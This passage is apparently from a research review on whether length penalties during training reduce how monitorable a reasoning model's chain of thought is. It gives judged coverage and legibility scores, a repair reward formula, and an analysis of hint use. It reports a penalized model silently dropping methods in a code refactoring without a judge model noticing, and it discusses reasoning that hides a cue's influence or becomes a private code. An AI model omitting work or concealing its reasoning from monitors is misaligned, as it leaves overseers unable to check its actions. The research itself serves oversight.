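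Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues, who penalized the number of words, found no consistent effect on monitorability. All of these tests cover only the narrow case of a cue planted in a question. In the code-refactoring experiment, the penalized model left out methods without mentioning it in its reasoning, and a judge model that read the reasoning could not detect the omission. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to test hidden objectives in long, multi-step tasks, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete the tasks reliably enough.

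### Whether the reasoning is complete

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested a length penalty that depended on whether the answer was correct, using a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They trained it for 200 steps on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and had a judge model rate each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on coverage and legibility. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output, and legibility measures whether a person could follow it unaided. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two.

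| Test | Before training | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The score fell steadily on all three tests, with the largest drop on questions like those used in training. The drops are modest: a chain rated 3 for coverage and 4 for legibility scores 3.46, so the average chain on GPQA-Diamond after training is similar to one that lost a single point for coverage. Lower coverage is also close to the intended effect of a length penalty, since shortening reasoning usually means leaving some of it out. The judged score doesn't measure whether a monitor looking for a particular kind of misbehaviour would need the missing steps.

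Anwar and colleagues then tried to repair the loss with a second round of training. It rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it, compared with the other chains sampled for the same question. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives output $i$ after chain $k$, and let $T_i$ be the length of output $i$ in tokens. In a group of $n$ chains, chain $i$ earns

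$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar p_i}, \qquad \bar p_i = \frac{p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in}}{n}$$

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, so the logarithm is $\log(0.8/0.35)$, or about 0.83. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after every chain, the reward would be zero, because the chain would add nothing beyond what the question already settled. The method concentrates on the least informative chains. It also limits how far the output that follows a given chain may change, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

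The reward uses no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't train the model to evade a particular one. With the looser of two limits on change, the training recovered 56% of the average loss on GPQA and kept 80% of the token savings. The corresponding figures were 42% and 82% on MMLU-Pro, and 24% and 73% on the AIME.

If the trade-off were linear, a developer who went halfway back from the compressed model to the original would recover about half the loss and keep about half the savings, so the two percentages would add up to 100. For the repair, they add up to 136 on GPQA and 125 on MMLU-Pro, but only 96 on the AIME. On competition mathematics, then, the repair did no better than compressing less.

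### What conditioning on correctness might change

How researchers define faithfulness explains more of the disagreement than how much they shorten the reasoning. Faithfulness fell in Arora and Zanette's experiments but rose in others that shortened reasoning more, by up to 85%. Both sets of experiments penalized length only for correct answers, and they used some of the same trained models. Like the stricter hint measure, the monitor in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests requires the reasoning to treat the cue as shaping the answer. By that standard, models mostly stayed open about the cue's influence under moderate compression. Losses appear when researchers count any mention of a hint, compress very heavily, or rate how much of the reasoning is present.

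None of these studies compares the openness of two models matched for length, one trained with a correct-only penalty and the other with an unconditioned penalty. The closest comparison is between the Kimi formula and L1 with the 512-token target. On Olmo3-7B, the Kimi formula led to shorter reasoning on MMLU than L1 did (590 tokens on average against 783), but higher accuracy (77% against 70%) and a smaller loss of monitorability on the medical questions. This goes against the idea that relative shortening alone determines the loss, although reasoning lengths on the medical questions may differ from those on MMLU. Besides treating wrong answers differently, L1 also differs from the Kimi formula by putting the target in the prompt and penalizing answers for being too short.

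A model that has learned to guess early writes little reasoning for a monitor to read, and it can use a hint as its guess. Penalizing length only when the answer is correct reduces the incentive to guess early, so it should preserve more of the reasoning on hard questions.

Conditioning could also do harm if the training questions contained hints that were usually right, such as a leaked answer or a user's correct suggestion. A model that followed the hint would be marked correct, and it would earn a larger bonus for answering at once than for explaining where the answer came from. Training would then directly discourage the explanation that a monitor needs. Training on competition problems can't show this effect, so the results above may understate the risk for models trained on documents, code repositories and conversations, where such hints are common.
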